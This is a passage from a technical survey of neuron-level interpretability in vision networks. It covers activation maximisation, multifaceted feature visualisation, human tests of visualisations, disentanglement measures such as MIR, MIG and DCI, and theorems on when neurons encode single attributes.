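Activation maximisation computes an input instead of searching for one. Erhan proposed it in 2009 as a search for the input with the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed length. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, Feucht and Bau report, this produced lines and curves in particular positions for early neurons and entire digits for late ones. The usual procedure is:

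1. Start from an image x of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient ∂a/∂x, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the neuron's activation a.
3. Change the image in that direction: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
4. Repeat until the activation reaches a chosen level or the steps run out.

Gradient ascent on the image resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes, as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out. For an active first-layer neuron, the gradient is the weight vector w, so every step adds a little of the weight image. For deeper neurons, the gradient depends on the image, and the search may stop at a local maximum, according to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025). For the neuron that outputs |p − q|, starting with p slightly above q leads to (p, q) = (1, 0),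 and starting with q slightly above p leads to (0, 1).

On photograph classifiers, the plain search produces images that strongly activate the neuron but that nobody can recognise. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

R is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. But the penalty can hide what the neuron responds to. With R = |p − q|, the objective for the edge neuron becomes (1 − λ)|p − q|, so for any λ above 1 the best image has no edge. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that hand-designed penalties may introduce biases. Magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses,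 instead treats the image as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave constant and changes only their alignment.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced most of the hand-designed penalties with an image generator. They used a network G that turns a code y, a list of numbers, into a realistic image, and searched for the best code instead of the best pixels:

y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖],  with λ = 0.005

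The generator, G, had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations of a late layer in CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The search also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real images. The results were far more realistic than earlier ones, with coherent objects and backgrounds. But the generator limits what can appear. It produced poor human and animal faces, and the images were worse for networks that differed more from CaffeNet.

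The images also looked realistic partly because the researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking ones. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports something similar for a network that predicts brain responses. Repeated searches targeting a face-selective brain area all gave face-like images, but the clearest face did not produce the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing examples by inspecting several runs, which gives clearer pictures but also favours those that are easiest to name.

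### Neurons with several preferred inputs

A single computed image can be misleading if quite different inputs activate the same neuron. In a simple case, the shape neuron's violet dot combines red squares and blue squares into a colour that neither has. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes the same problem in a neuron for bell peppers. Different parts of the image may develop towards peppers of different colours or in different arrangements, which produces a jumble.

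To solve this, they started the search from several different images. For an output neuron, they took about 1,300 training images of its class and recorded the 4,096 activations each image produced in a late layer. They reduced these to two numbers per image and grouped the images into ten clusters. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and ran activation maximisation from each average. For a hidden neuron, they started with the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most.

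The images for the pepper neuron showed a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. The images for the grocery store neuron showed rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front. The researchers call these a neuron's facets. In the first two layers, a neuron's facets did not differ noticeably. From the third layer onwards they differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers also in the number and type of objects.

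The variety suggests that deeper neurons respond to an object across changes in its colour and position, but the strength of the response may still vary with those changes. If the pepper neuron were twice as active for red peppers as for green ones, it would be mixed, yet both colours could still appear among its facets.

The number of facets is also the researcher's choice. For one neuron in a late hidden layer, the method produced what looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver, and the real images that activated the neuron most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggest the label "something underwater", but they could not determine whether the neuron combines several things or the clusters were not pure enough. Two further methods did not settle the question. In other cases, starting images as different as a photocopier and a truck led to the same yellow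 dog, so the method can miss facets as well as blend them.

### Changing a classifier's neurons and rendering the effect

Researchers can connect a classifier to a network that generates images. In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) connected the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 classifier to the image generator StyleGAN-XL. They generated 5,000 images for each of several classes, recorded the classifier's activations, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the generator's code from the activations. They could then change one neuron's activation, convert the resulting activations into a code and look at the new image, much as in a latent traversal.

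To examine all 2,048 neurons, they automated the comparison. A second network marked nine parts of a dog, such as the legs, ears and snout, and the researchers measured how each part's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle changed. If x lists the changes in k measurements, their sparsity score is

s = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 if only one measurement changes and 0 if all change equally. With nine measurements and equal changes in two of them, it is still about 0.79, so a fairly high score does not guarantee a single attribute.

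A few neurons scored very high and mainly affected the legs, the eyes or the ears, while most scored lower. The high-scoring neurons varied with the breed of dog. Some groups of neurons changed several parts together. In other examples, one neuron affected colour and another changed the size of the cap in several kinds of fungi. Wehrheim and colleagues conclude that single neurons can encode "partially disentangled" features.

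The consistency across fungi is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is linear and raising a neuron by a given amount therefore changes the generator's code in the same way for every starting image. The formula also captures which image features accompany a neuron's activation, not which ones cause it, so a generated image in which only the legs grow does not prove that longer legs alone would activate the neuron. The researchers could test this by feeding the classifier images that differ only in leg length. So far the method applies only to generated images, and it does not work for vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches.

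### What the strongest response leaves open

Two neurons can have the same best input but respond very differently to other inputs. For example, one neuron sums the 25 red values, and another has a weight of 25 on each red value and a bias of −600. Both output their maximum of 25 for a completely red grid and 0 for a grid without red, and their weight images are identical apart from scale. But the summing neuron is active for every red picture, while the one with the bias is active only for the large red square.

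Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose we know a neuron's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and want to predict its activation for some other input. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the neuron's range. They show that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if all else we know is that the neuron belongs to a neural network, even one trained in the usual way. We cannot even reliably tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

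Extra knowledge helps only if it is very strong. A guarantee exists for a neuron known to be constant or to depend linearly on a single number, but not for a linear neuron with two or more inputs. This differs from the result for first-layer weights because Geirhos and colleagues let each pixel vary from 0 to 1, so the best input reveals only the signs of the weights. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that the neurons of ordinary networks are this unpredictable.

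The paper also shows that a network can be deliberately altered to produce misleading visualisations. The researchers added small circuits to InceptionV1, each with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from computed images with 99.49 per cent accuracy. For photographs, the circuit passes on the activation of one neuron, such as a feather detector, and for computed images it passes on the activation of an unrelated neuron. Every visualisation in the last layer then showed the wrong thing, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a second network, a different technique made the visualisations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

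Most networks contain no such circuits, so the researchers also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised neurons in its last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class, and fed the images back in. If the network processes a visualisation of the cat neuron as it processes photographs of cats, the two should produce similar activations in the earlier layers too. On a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, the visualisations stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. This test covers one network and one visualisation method. It also does not show that the images suggest the wrong label, only that they activate the right neuron through different activity in the earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form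 hypotheses rather than to confirm them. They also recommend always showing them alongside real images, although real images can be manipulated too.

### Testing the pictures on people

If the images are informative, people who see them should be able to predict a neuron's response to new photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this for convolutional neurons in InceptionV1. Participants saw some images that activated a neuron very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate it more. The examples were either computed images or real photographs.

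In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with computed images and 92 per cent of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants did not do significantly better on neurons that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones. The two new photographs came from the extremes of the neuron's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The results therefore do not show how well people would predict intermediate responses, where many mixed neurons would become apparent.

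*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a neuron. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the task, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and chose the one that activated the neuron more. They were right 68 per cent of the time when shown images computed to activate the neuron strongly, and 60 per cent when shown no examples. The computed images had no substantial advantage over simpler alternatives. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks and found that neither larger networks nor larger training sets made neurons easier to understand.

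A later control experiment cast doubt on some of these numbers. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-photograph task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants would have been expected to score 50 per cent by guessing. They scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 had looked easier to understand in the original task, with a score of 83 per cent against 80 for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, by about 26 points to 23.

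This objection probably doesn't remove the advantage of real photographs. Borowski and colleagues also ran a condition in which participants saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Accuracy was 65 per cent with a computed image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. They tested features of six vision transformers rather than single neurons, which they thought too often respond to a mix of things. An additional network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted these features from a single late layer of each transformer, as directions across many neurons. Participants saw a computed image for a feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly and maps of where it was active in those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected the feature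 to be active in a new photograph or described it in their own words. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a standard classifier scored 86, and four newer general-purpose networks scored between 71 and 80. People found features easier to locate and describe when the activation was confined to a small part of the image. They were most confident when describing the features of a network called DINOv2, even though it came last both on the clicking task and in how well different people's descriptions agreed.

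## Measuring responses to controlled changes of colour, shape and size

If a picture set contains every combination of colour, shape and size, a researcher can record a neuron's activation for each combination and calculate how much each attribute contributes to it. The neuron's strongest responses alone do not show how it behaves on other inputs.

The eight pictures in the first section form such a set. Neuron A has a weight of 2 on the red value of the centre pixel. Neuron B adds the centre pixel's red value to both colour values of the middle pixel in the top row. Neuron C copies the red value of a corner pixel, which only the large square covers.

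| Picture | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Small red square | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Large red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Small red cross | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Large blue square | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Small blue square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large blue cross | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Small blue cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A depends on colour alone. B depends on colour and size, and C depends on all three attributes.

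### Splitting the variance of a neuron

The analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, expresses this in numbers:

1. Average the neuron's activation over all pictures. Call the result m.
2. For each value of an attribute, average the activation over the pictures with that value and subtract m. The result is the effect of that value.
3. Square the effects of an attribute's values and average them. This gives the variance due to that attribute.
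4. For each pair of attributes, average the activation over the pictures that share both values, then subtract m and the two separate effects. Anything left over is an interaction. Square and average it as before, and treat the combination of all three attributes in the same way.

Because every combination occurs equally often, the parts add up to the neuron's total variance.

For B, m is 1. B's average response is 1.5 for red pictures and 0.5 for blue ones, so the effects of colour are +0.5 and −0.5 and the variance due to colour is 0.25. The variance due to size is also 0.25. The total variance is 0.5, so half of it comes from colour and half from size, with no interaction. All of A's variance comes from colour.

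For C, m is 1/8 and the total variance is 7/64. Its average is 1/4 for red pictures and 0 for blue ones, which makes the effects ±1/8 and the variance 1/64, or 1/7 of the total. Shape and size also account for 1/7 each. The remaining 4/7 comes from interactions, because colour makes a difference to C only if the object is a large square. To see why the shares are equal, let c, s and g be +1 for red, square and large, and −1 otherwise. Then

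C = (1 + c)(1 + s)(1 + g)/8 = (1 + c + s + g + cs + cg + sg + csg)/8

and each of the seven terms that vary contributes the same amount.

In the neuron from the first section that sums all 25 red values, colour accounts for 55 per cent of the variance, shape and size for just under 10 per cent each, and interactions for 26 per cent. Interactions can also account for all of a neuron's variance. If a neuron outputs c·s, its average output is the same for red and blue pictures, and the same for squares and crosses, so neither colour nor shape has an effect of its own, although the output depends entirely on the two together.

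The procedure is the same for larger sets such as 3D Shapes, where the researcher calculates the effect of object hue from ten averages instead of two. For a convolutional neuron, the researcher must first reduce the activation map to one number. Taking the highest value in the map discards its location, which can make the neuron seem insensitive to position.

### Mutual information and the mutual information ratio

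Variance depends on how much the activation changes. Mutual information instead measures how much the activation reduces our uncertainty about an attribute:

I(attribute; activation) = H(attribute) − H(attribute | activation)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each value. An attribute with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) notes that mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent, and highest if each determines the other.

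A's activation always reveals the colour, so A has 1 bit of mutual information with colour and none with shape or size. B reveals the colour when it outputs 0 or 2, which happens for half the pictures. When it outputs 1, red and blue are equally likely. B therefore has 0.5 bit of mutual information with colour and, by the same reasoning, 0.5 bit with size. C outputs 1 for one of the eight pictures, which is red. For the other seven, three of which are red, the remaining uncertainty about the colour is 0.985 bit. C's mutual information with colour is therefore 1 − (7/8 × 0.985), or about 0.14 bit, and it is the same for shape and size.

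Whittington and colleagues use these numbers to score a whole layer. For each neuron n, they divide its largest mutual information with any attribute by the sum over all attributes:

rₙ = max I / Σ I

They then average rₙ over the active neurons and rescale the average so that a neuron with no preference scores 0. With F attributes, the mutual information ratio (MIR) is

MIR = (average of rₙ − 1/F) / (1 − 1/F)

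The ratios for A, B and C are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Their average is 0.611, so the MIR is (0.611 − 0.333)/0.667, or about 0.42. The score gives C the same weight as A, even though C carries far less information about any attribute.

Whittington and colleagues do not propose the MIR as a gold standard, noting that it can be low even when disentanglement is nearly perfect, because small amounts of information about many attributes add up. With six attributes, a neuron that shares 1 bit with one attribute and 0.05 bit with each of the others has a ratio of only 0.8.

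Mutual information also does not account for the magnitude of a response. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 for red objects and adds 0.1 if the object is large. Its four possible activations (0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1) reveal both colour and size, so it shares 1 bit with each and has a ratio of 1/2. Yet colour accounts for 99.75 per cent of its variance. Whether the difference of 0.1 matters depends on what later layers do with it.

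The result for such a neuron may depend on how its activations are binned. Activations in trained networks usually take many different values, and a common way to estimate mutual information is to sort them into bins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 10,000 pictures and 20 bins per neuron. If 20 equally wide bins cover the range from 0 to 2.1, then 0 and 0.1 fall into the first bin and 2 and 2.1 into the last. The estimate is then 1 bit for colour and 0 bits for size, so the mixed neuron appears to encode only colour. Julka and colleagues list this sensitivity to binning among the weaknesses of existing measures.

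### The mutual information gap and DCI

The MIR compares attributes for each neuron. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which compares neurons for each attribute. To calculate the gap for an attribute, we take the two neurons that share the most information with it, subtract the smaller amount from the larger, and divide by the attribute's entropy. The MIG is the average gap over all attributes. In our example, neurons A and B share the most information with colour, and the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gaps for shape and size are 0.14 and 0.36, so the MIG is about 0.33.

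Chen and colleagues use a gap so that the score falls if the encoding is rotated or if several neurons repeat the same attribute. The rotated layer of the first section gets a MIG of 0 because each of its neurons shares half a bit of information with colour and half a bit with shape. Chen and colleagues also point out that the classifier test used with the β-VAE cannot detect whether attributes line up with single neurons.

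Because Whittington and colleagues allow several neurons per attribute, the MIR has no such penalty for repetition, and the two scores can disagree completely:

| Layer | MIR | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron each for colour, shape and size | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with a second colour neuron | 1 | 0.67 |
| Three colour neurons | 1 | 0 |
| One neuron with a different activation for each of the eight pictures, and two inactive neurons | 0 | 1 |

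The third layer gets a perfect MIR although it contains no information about shape or size. In the last layer, a single neuron encodes all three attributes. It shares 1 bit with each of them, and no other neuron shares any, so every gap is 1. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such scores, notes that the MIG does not directly measure whether a neuron encodes more than one attribute. The MIR is therefore more relevant for testing whether neurons encode single attributes, provided that the researcher also checks which attributes the layer encodes.

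A third approach, by Eastwood and Williams, trains a separate model, called a probe, to predict the attributes from the layer. According to *DCI-ES* (2022), the probe yields a table of how important each neuron is for predicting each attribute. The method is called DCI after the initials of its three scores. Disentanglement is high if each neuron is important for only one attribute, completeness is high if each attribute needs only one neuron, and informativeness reflects how accurate the predictions are. A neuron's disentanglement score uses the same entropy formula as the comparison with macaque neurons, but with attributes in place of latent neurons.

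DCI thus separates two properties that the MIG combines, but a neuron can be important to the probe for an attribute that it does not encode. In a layer with only A and B, where red and large are coded as 1 and blue and small as 0, a linear probe can compute colour as A/2 and size as B − A/2. It needs A for size because subtracting A/2 removes the colour from B. If importance is the absolute value of the weight, A is equally important for both attributes and scores 0, while B is important only for size and scores 1. These scores wrongly suggest that A is the mixed neuron and B the pure one. Other probes can give different importances, and Julka and colleagues warn that DCI depends heavily on the choice of model and its settings.

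### Correlated attributes

In the examples so far, the attributes were independent of one another. If instead three-quarters of the red objects are large and three-quarters of the blue ones are small, colour helps to predict size. Neuron A has not changed and still responds only to colour, but it now shares about 0.19 bit of information with size, so its ratio falls from 1 to 0.84.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, correct for this with a score called conditional information-theoretic modularity (CInfoM). They measure how much the activation reveals about an attribute when all the other attributes are already known:

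I(activation; attribute | others) = I(activation; all attributes) − I(activation; others)

They divide the result by the uncertainty that remains about the attribute once the others are known, and combine the values as in the MIR. If we know an object's colour and shape, A adds no information about its size, so A's ratio returns to 1.

Conditioning also detects neurons that depend on a combination of attributes. The neuron that outputs c·s shares no information with colour or shape separately, so its ratio in the MIR would be 0/0. But once we know either attribute, the neuron's activation determines the other. It therefore gets a value of 1 for each attribute and a ratio of 1/2. For the original eight pictures, where the attributes are independent, A, B and C have the same ratios as before and the CInfoM is again 0.42.

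Dorrell and colleagues also use a version that measures only the information a linear predictor can extract. It suits networks whose next step is a weighted sum, because a weighted sum can use only that information.

Correlations between variables can greatly affect how many neurons appear to be mixed. Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, recorded neurons in the hippocampus of 16 freely moving mice and compared their activity with 17 variables, such as position, speed and contact with objects. At first, 1,480 neurons, each counted once per recording session, seemed to respond to two or more variables. After the researchers accounted for correlations between the variables, 868 remained, a drop of 41.4 per cent. Most of the drop came from rules about how the variables are related, such as that freezing is a kind of rest. The researchers applied the conditional test to the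 260 pairs of related variables that the rules did not resolve, and in 92.7 per cent of those the neuron still appeared to respond to both variables. The size of the drop therefore depends a good deal on the researchers' judgements about how the variables are related.

No calculation can separate the effects of attributes that always change together. If every red object is large and every blue one is small, colour determines size, and the CInfoM formula divides by zero. Pospelov and colleagues give the practical example of an object that never moves, where a response to the object looks the same as a response to its location. A picture set that includes every combination avoids this problem for the attributes it varies.

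### A survey of local codes in small networks

Researchers can control the data completely by designing it themselves. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) used artificial patterns to find out when hidden neurons become highly selective for one class of input.

Each input was a list of 500 zeros and ones and belonged to one of ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions that were always 1 for its members, so the block was an attribute they all shared. The other 450 positions were filled at random. The standard training set had 500 inputs, 50 per class. The networks had one hidden layer, and for each class they had to output a particular pattern of 50 numbers, half of them ones. Gale and colleagues trained at least ten networks for each setting they plotted, for 45,000 passes through the data, and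 all the networks learned the task perfectly.

They call a neuron a local code for a class if its activations for that class do not overlap with its activations for any other input. For a neuron that is more active for the class, the selectivity is

lowest activation within the class − highest activation outside it

A neuron counted if this gap was above 0.05 on an activation scale of 0 to 1. Some neurons instead had lower activations for one class than for everything else.

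Usually, 0 to 10 per cent of the hidden neurons were local codes. The number of local codes was highest in networks with about 1,000 hidden neurons, and their share was highest in networks with about 500. The researchers suggest that larger layers have so much spare capacity that they do not need local codes.

Local codes were also more common when there were fewer examples per class and when the random part of the input contained few ones, which made the block stand out. They became rarer when the researchers made this shared feature less reliable by randomly switching some of the block's ones to zero. They disappeared when about 40 per cent were switched, even though the block's share of ones was still nearly twice that of the rest of the input.

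The form of the output also had a strong effect. When the network had one output neuron per class instead of the 50-number pattern, very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer. Switching from a smooth activation function to ReLU produced slightly more local codes.

Gale and colleagues also tried dropout, a training technique that temporarily disables a random share of the hidden neurons. They trained between 220 and 310 networks for each level of dropout.

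| Share of hidden neurons disabled | Average number of local codes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.4 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 16.1 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 20.7 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 34.5 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 73.8 | 0–125 |

With only ten classes, an average of 74 means that many neurons duplicated one another. The researchers interpret this as protection against noise, since the network can lose some of a class's detectors and still have others. But the increase is clear only at dropout levels above those normally used in training, and at 20 per cent the average was slightly lower than without dropout.

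The survey shows that selective neurons can arise in networks that were not designed to produce them, at least when the data contain an easy shortcut, but it does not show that these neurons depend on only one attribute. For example, the neuron that sums all the red values meets the criterion for a local code for "red", although it depends on more than one attribute. The criterion can also exclude neurons with a strong preference, because a single input on the wrong side disqualifies them.

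### How the measure, the threshold and the test pictures change the label

A popular alternative compares averages. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) defines the class selectivity of a neuron as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average for all other classes. If we treat red and blue as the classes, our three neurons compare as follows:

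| Measure, applied to colour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to colour | 100% | 50% | 14% |
| Mutual information with colour (bits) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Class selectivity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gap between red and blue activations | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum informedness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

C gets a perfect class selectivity because it is never active for blue pictures, even though it responds to only one of the four red ones. The measure in the last row corrects for this. It is the share of red pictures with activation above a threshold, plus the share of blue pictures with activation below it, minus 1, using the threshold that gives the highest result.

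The discrepancy also appears in larger networks. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared these and other measures on 5,210 hidden neurons of AlexNet, using about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. Class selectivity and precision (the share of one class among the 60 photographs that activate a neuron most) both gave misleadingly high values. Even the most selective neurons missed many members of their class, responded to many other photographs, or both. The two measures can also disagree. In an example from *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a neuron that responds to ten pictures of cats and nothing else has a class selectivity of 1 but a precision of only 0.11.

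With any measure, a neuron's label depends on the minimum value chosen. Pospelov and colleagues required at least 0.04 bit and a test of statistical significance. If that minimum were the only requirement, C would count as selective for colour, shape and size. With a minimum of 0.2 bit, C would have no label, while A and B would keep theirs. The neuron that sums the red values is labelled "colour" if the cut-off is half the variance, but mixed if it is 90 per cent. The count of local codes has a similar weakness. The 2018 survey reports in one place that the number of selective neurons stopped changing once a network was fully accurate, but in another that longer training produced more of them, possibly because more neurons crossed the threshold.

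The choice of test pictures can matter even more. If all the pictures show large objects, B outputs 2 for red and 1 for blue. All its variance comes from colour, it shares a full bit of information with colour, and its activations for the two colours do not overlap, so it looks like a colour neuron. If all the pictures show large squares, C looks like one too. If they all show small objects, C is never active, and a researcher might discard it as unused. In each case the measurements are correct for the pictures shown, and further analysis of the same pictures would not reveal the mistake.

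With real images, it is often unclear which attributes to vary. Gale and colleagues describe a neuron in a human brain that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The patient had seen only about 100 pictures, and a later estimate was that between 50 and 150 others would have activated the neuron. They also consider a network that has learned to recognise tanks from pictures in which the sky behind the tanks is always blue. To tell whether one of its neurons detects tanks or blue sky, a researcher would need pictures of tanks under grey skies and of blue skies without tanks.

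## Theorems on when a neuron carries one attribute

Measurements show how one trained network encodes the attributes, but researchers have also tried to prove which encoding a network should learn. One theorem shows that there can be no general guarantee that a network trained on unlabelled data will encode one attribute in each neuron. Later theorems show that neurons will encode single attributes under additional assumptions about the neurons and the data.

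### Why pictures alone do not determine the attributes

Suppose pictures vary in two independent attributes, hue and size, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. We can construct a different pair of attributes that explains the same pictures equally well:

1. Convert hue and size separately into normally distributed numbers. A value of 0.5 becomes 0, and a value of 0.84 becomes 1, because 84 per cent of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.
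2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, as in the rotated layer of the first section. Two independent standard normal numbers remain independent and standard normal after any rotation.
3. Convert each number back to a value between 0 and 1.

An object with hue 0.84 and size 0.5 becomes (1, 0) after the first step, (0.71, 0.71) after the second and (0.76, 0.76) after the third. An object with hue 0.5 and size 0.5 ends up at (0.5, 0.5), so changing the hue alone changes both new attributes. Like hue and size, the new attributes are independent and evenly spread, and each pair of values corresponds to exactly one object. A process that started from the new pair, reversed the three steps and then drew the object would therefore produce each picture as often as the original process does.

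Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turn this construction into an impossibility theorem. For any two or more independent attributes with a probability density, they prove that infinitely many alternative sets exist in which every new attribute depends on every old one. A training method given only the pictures cannot determine which set produced them. If its neurons match one set perfectly, they are mixed neurons with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this problem remains even with unlimited data.

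For normally distributed attributes, the alternative set is a plain rotation of the original, so the encoding loses only its axis alignment and remains disentangled in the wider sense. But a rotation whose angle grows with the distance from the centre also preserves the normal distribution. After this rotation, the attributes no longer each have a fixed direction, so the wider definition does not avoid the problem.

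The theorem does not cover attributes with a few separate values, such as red and blue, because they have no probability density, but these attributes can be ambiguous in a similar way. In the first section's four-picture example, where c is the colour and s the shape, the pair (c, c·s) is just as independent and evenly distributed as (c, s), so the frequencies of the pictures give no reason to prefer s to c·s. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* notes that the proof also requires the attributes to be independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

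The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but a particular method may still succeed on particular data. Real pictures may have a structure that makes hue and size easier to learn than their mixtures. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires a method biased towards certain solutions and data for which those solutions are correct. In experiments with more than 12,000 networks, they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels.

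Extra information can also remove the ambiguity. It could come from grouping pictures that share an attribute, letting the network interact with its surroundings, or using the order of frames in a video. Restricting how the attributes combine can also help. For example, if the data are weighted sums of independent attributes that are not normally distributed, the classical method of independent component analysis can recover the attributes.

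### Why single-attribute neurons save energy

Whittington and colleagues start from two properties of biological neurons. Firing rates cannot be negative, and activity uses energy. In their model, every activation must be at least zero, and a layer's energy is the sum of its squared activations, averaged over all inputs. In an artificial network, ReLU guarantees non-negative activations, and a training penalty on squared activations encourages low energy.

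Low energy favours particular axes because activations cannot be negative. Each neuron therefore needs a bias large enough to keep its lowest weighted sum from falling below zero, and the size of that bias depends on how the axes are rotated. If negative activations were allowed, low energy would not favour any axes, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

For example, suppose two independent attributes, e₁ and e₂, each have mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. One layer has a separate neuron for each attribute, and another has two mixed neurons, 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. The first mixed neuron's weighted sum reaches its minimum, −1.4a, when e₁ = −a and e₂ = a. This combination can occur because the attributes are independent, so the bias has to allow for it.

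| | Aligned pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) |
| Total variance | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| Smallest possible bias per neuron | a | 1.4a |
| Sum of squared biases | 2a² | 3.92a² |
| Energy for evenly spread attributes | 2.67a² | 4.59a² |

The energy is the total variance plus the sum of squared biases. The last row uses σ² = a²/3, the variance of an attribute that is equally likely to have any value in its range. For a rotation by an angle θ, the squared biases add up to

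2a²(1 + |sin 2θ|)

This is lowest at multiples of 90 degrees, where each neuron depends on one attribute, and highest at 45 degrees. The rotated layer in the first section is the worst case, where a = 1 and each neuron needs the bias of √2 that prevented ReLU from merging the two blue pictures.

Whittington and colleagues prove the general result for any number of neurons and attributes. They consider encodings of the form z = Me + b, in which the activations are nonnegative and their variances add up to a fixed amount C. Among these, all encodings with the least energy have at most one attribute per neuron. The proof has three steps:

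1. The attributes have mean 0, so a neuron's average activation is its bias. Its average squared activation is therefore its variance plus its squared bias.
2. Neuron j needs a bias of at least a(|Mⱼ₁| + |Mⱼ₂| + …), because independent attributes can all take their worst values together. Any larger bias wastes energy.
3. Squaring this sum gives the square of each weight and the products of different weights. The fixed variance C determines the total of the squares.

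The result is

energy = (1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σ_{k≠l} |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

Only the double sum depends on how the weights are distributed. It is zero exactly when no neuron has two non-zero weights.

The variance condition keeps the layer from switching off entirely, but does not require it to encode every attribute. A layer can satisfy the theorem with one colour neuron and nothing else, or with three colour neurons. The theorem also assumes that the network receives the attributes directly, as the chair network received its zoom and rotation settings.

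### Theorem 2 and its correction

In their second theorem, Whittington and colleagues consider a network that receives the attributes already mixed. The data are x = De, where the columns of the table D give the effect of each attribute on the data. The layer must allow an exact linear reconstruction, x = Wz + bₓ, so it can no longer drop an attribute. The current version of the paper states the theorem under these conditions:

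- The attributes are independent and have the same mean, variance and range as before.
- The columns of D are perpendicular and equally long, so that every attribute affects the data equally strongly and in its own direction.
- The layer is a linear function of the attributes, z = Me + b, and its activations are never negative.
- The squares of the reconstruction weights W add up to a fixed number K.

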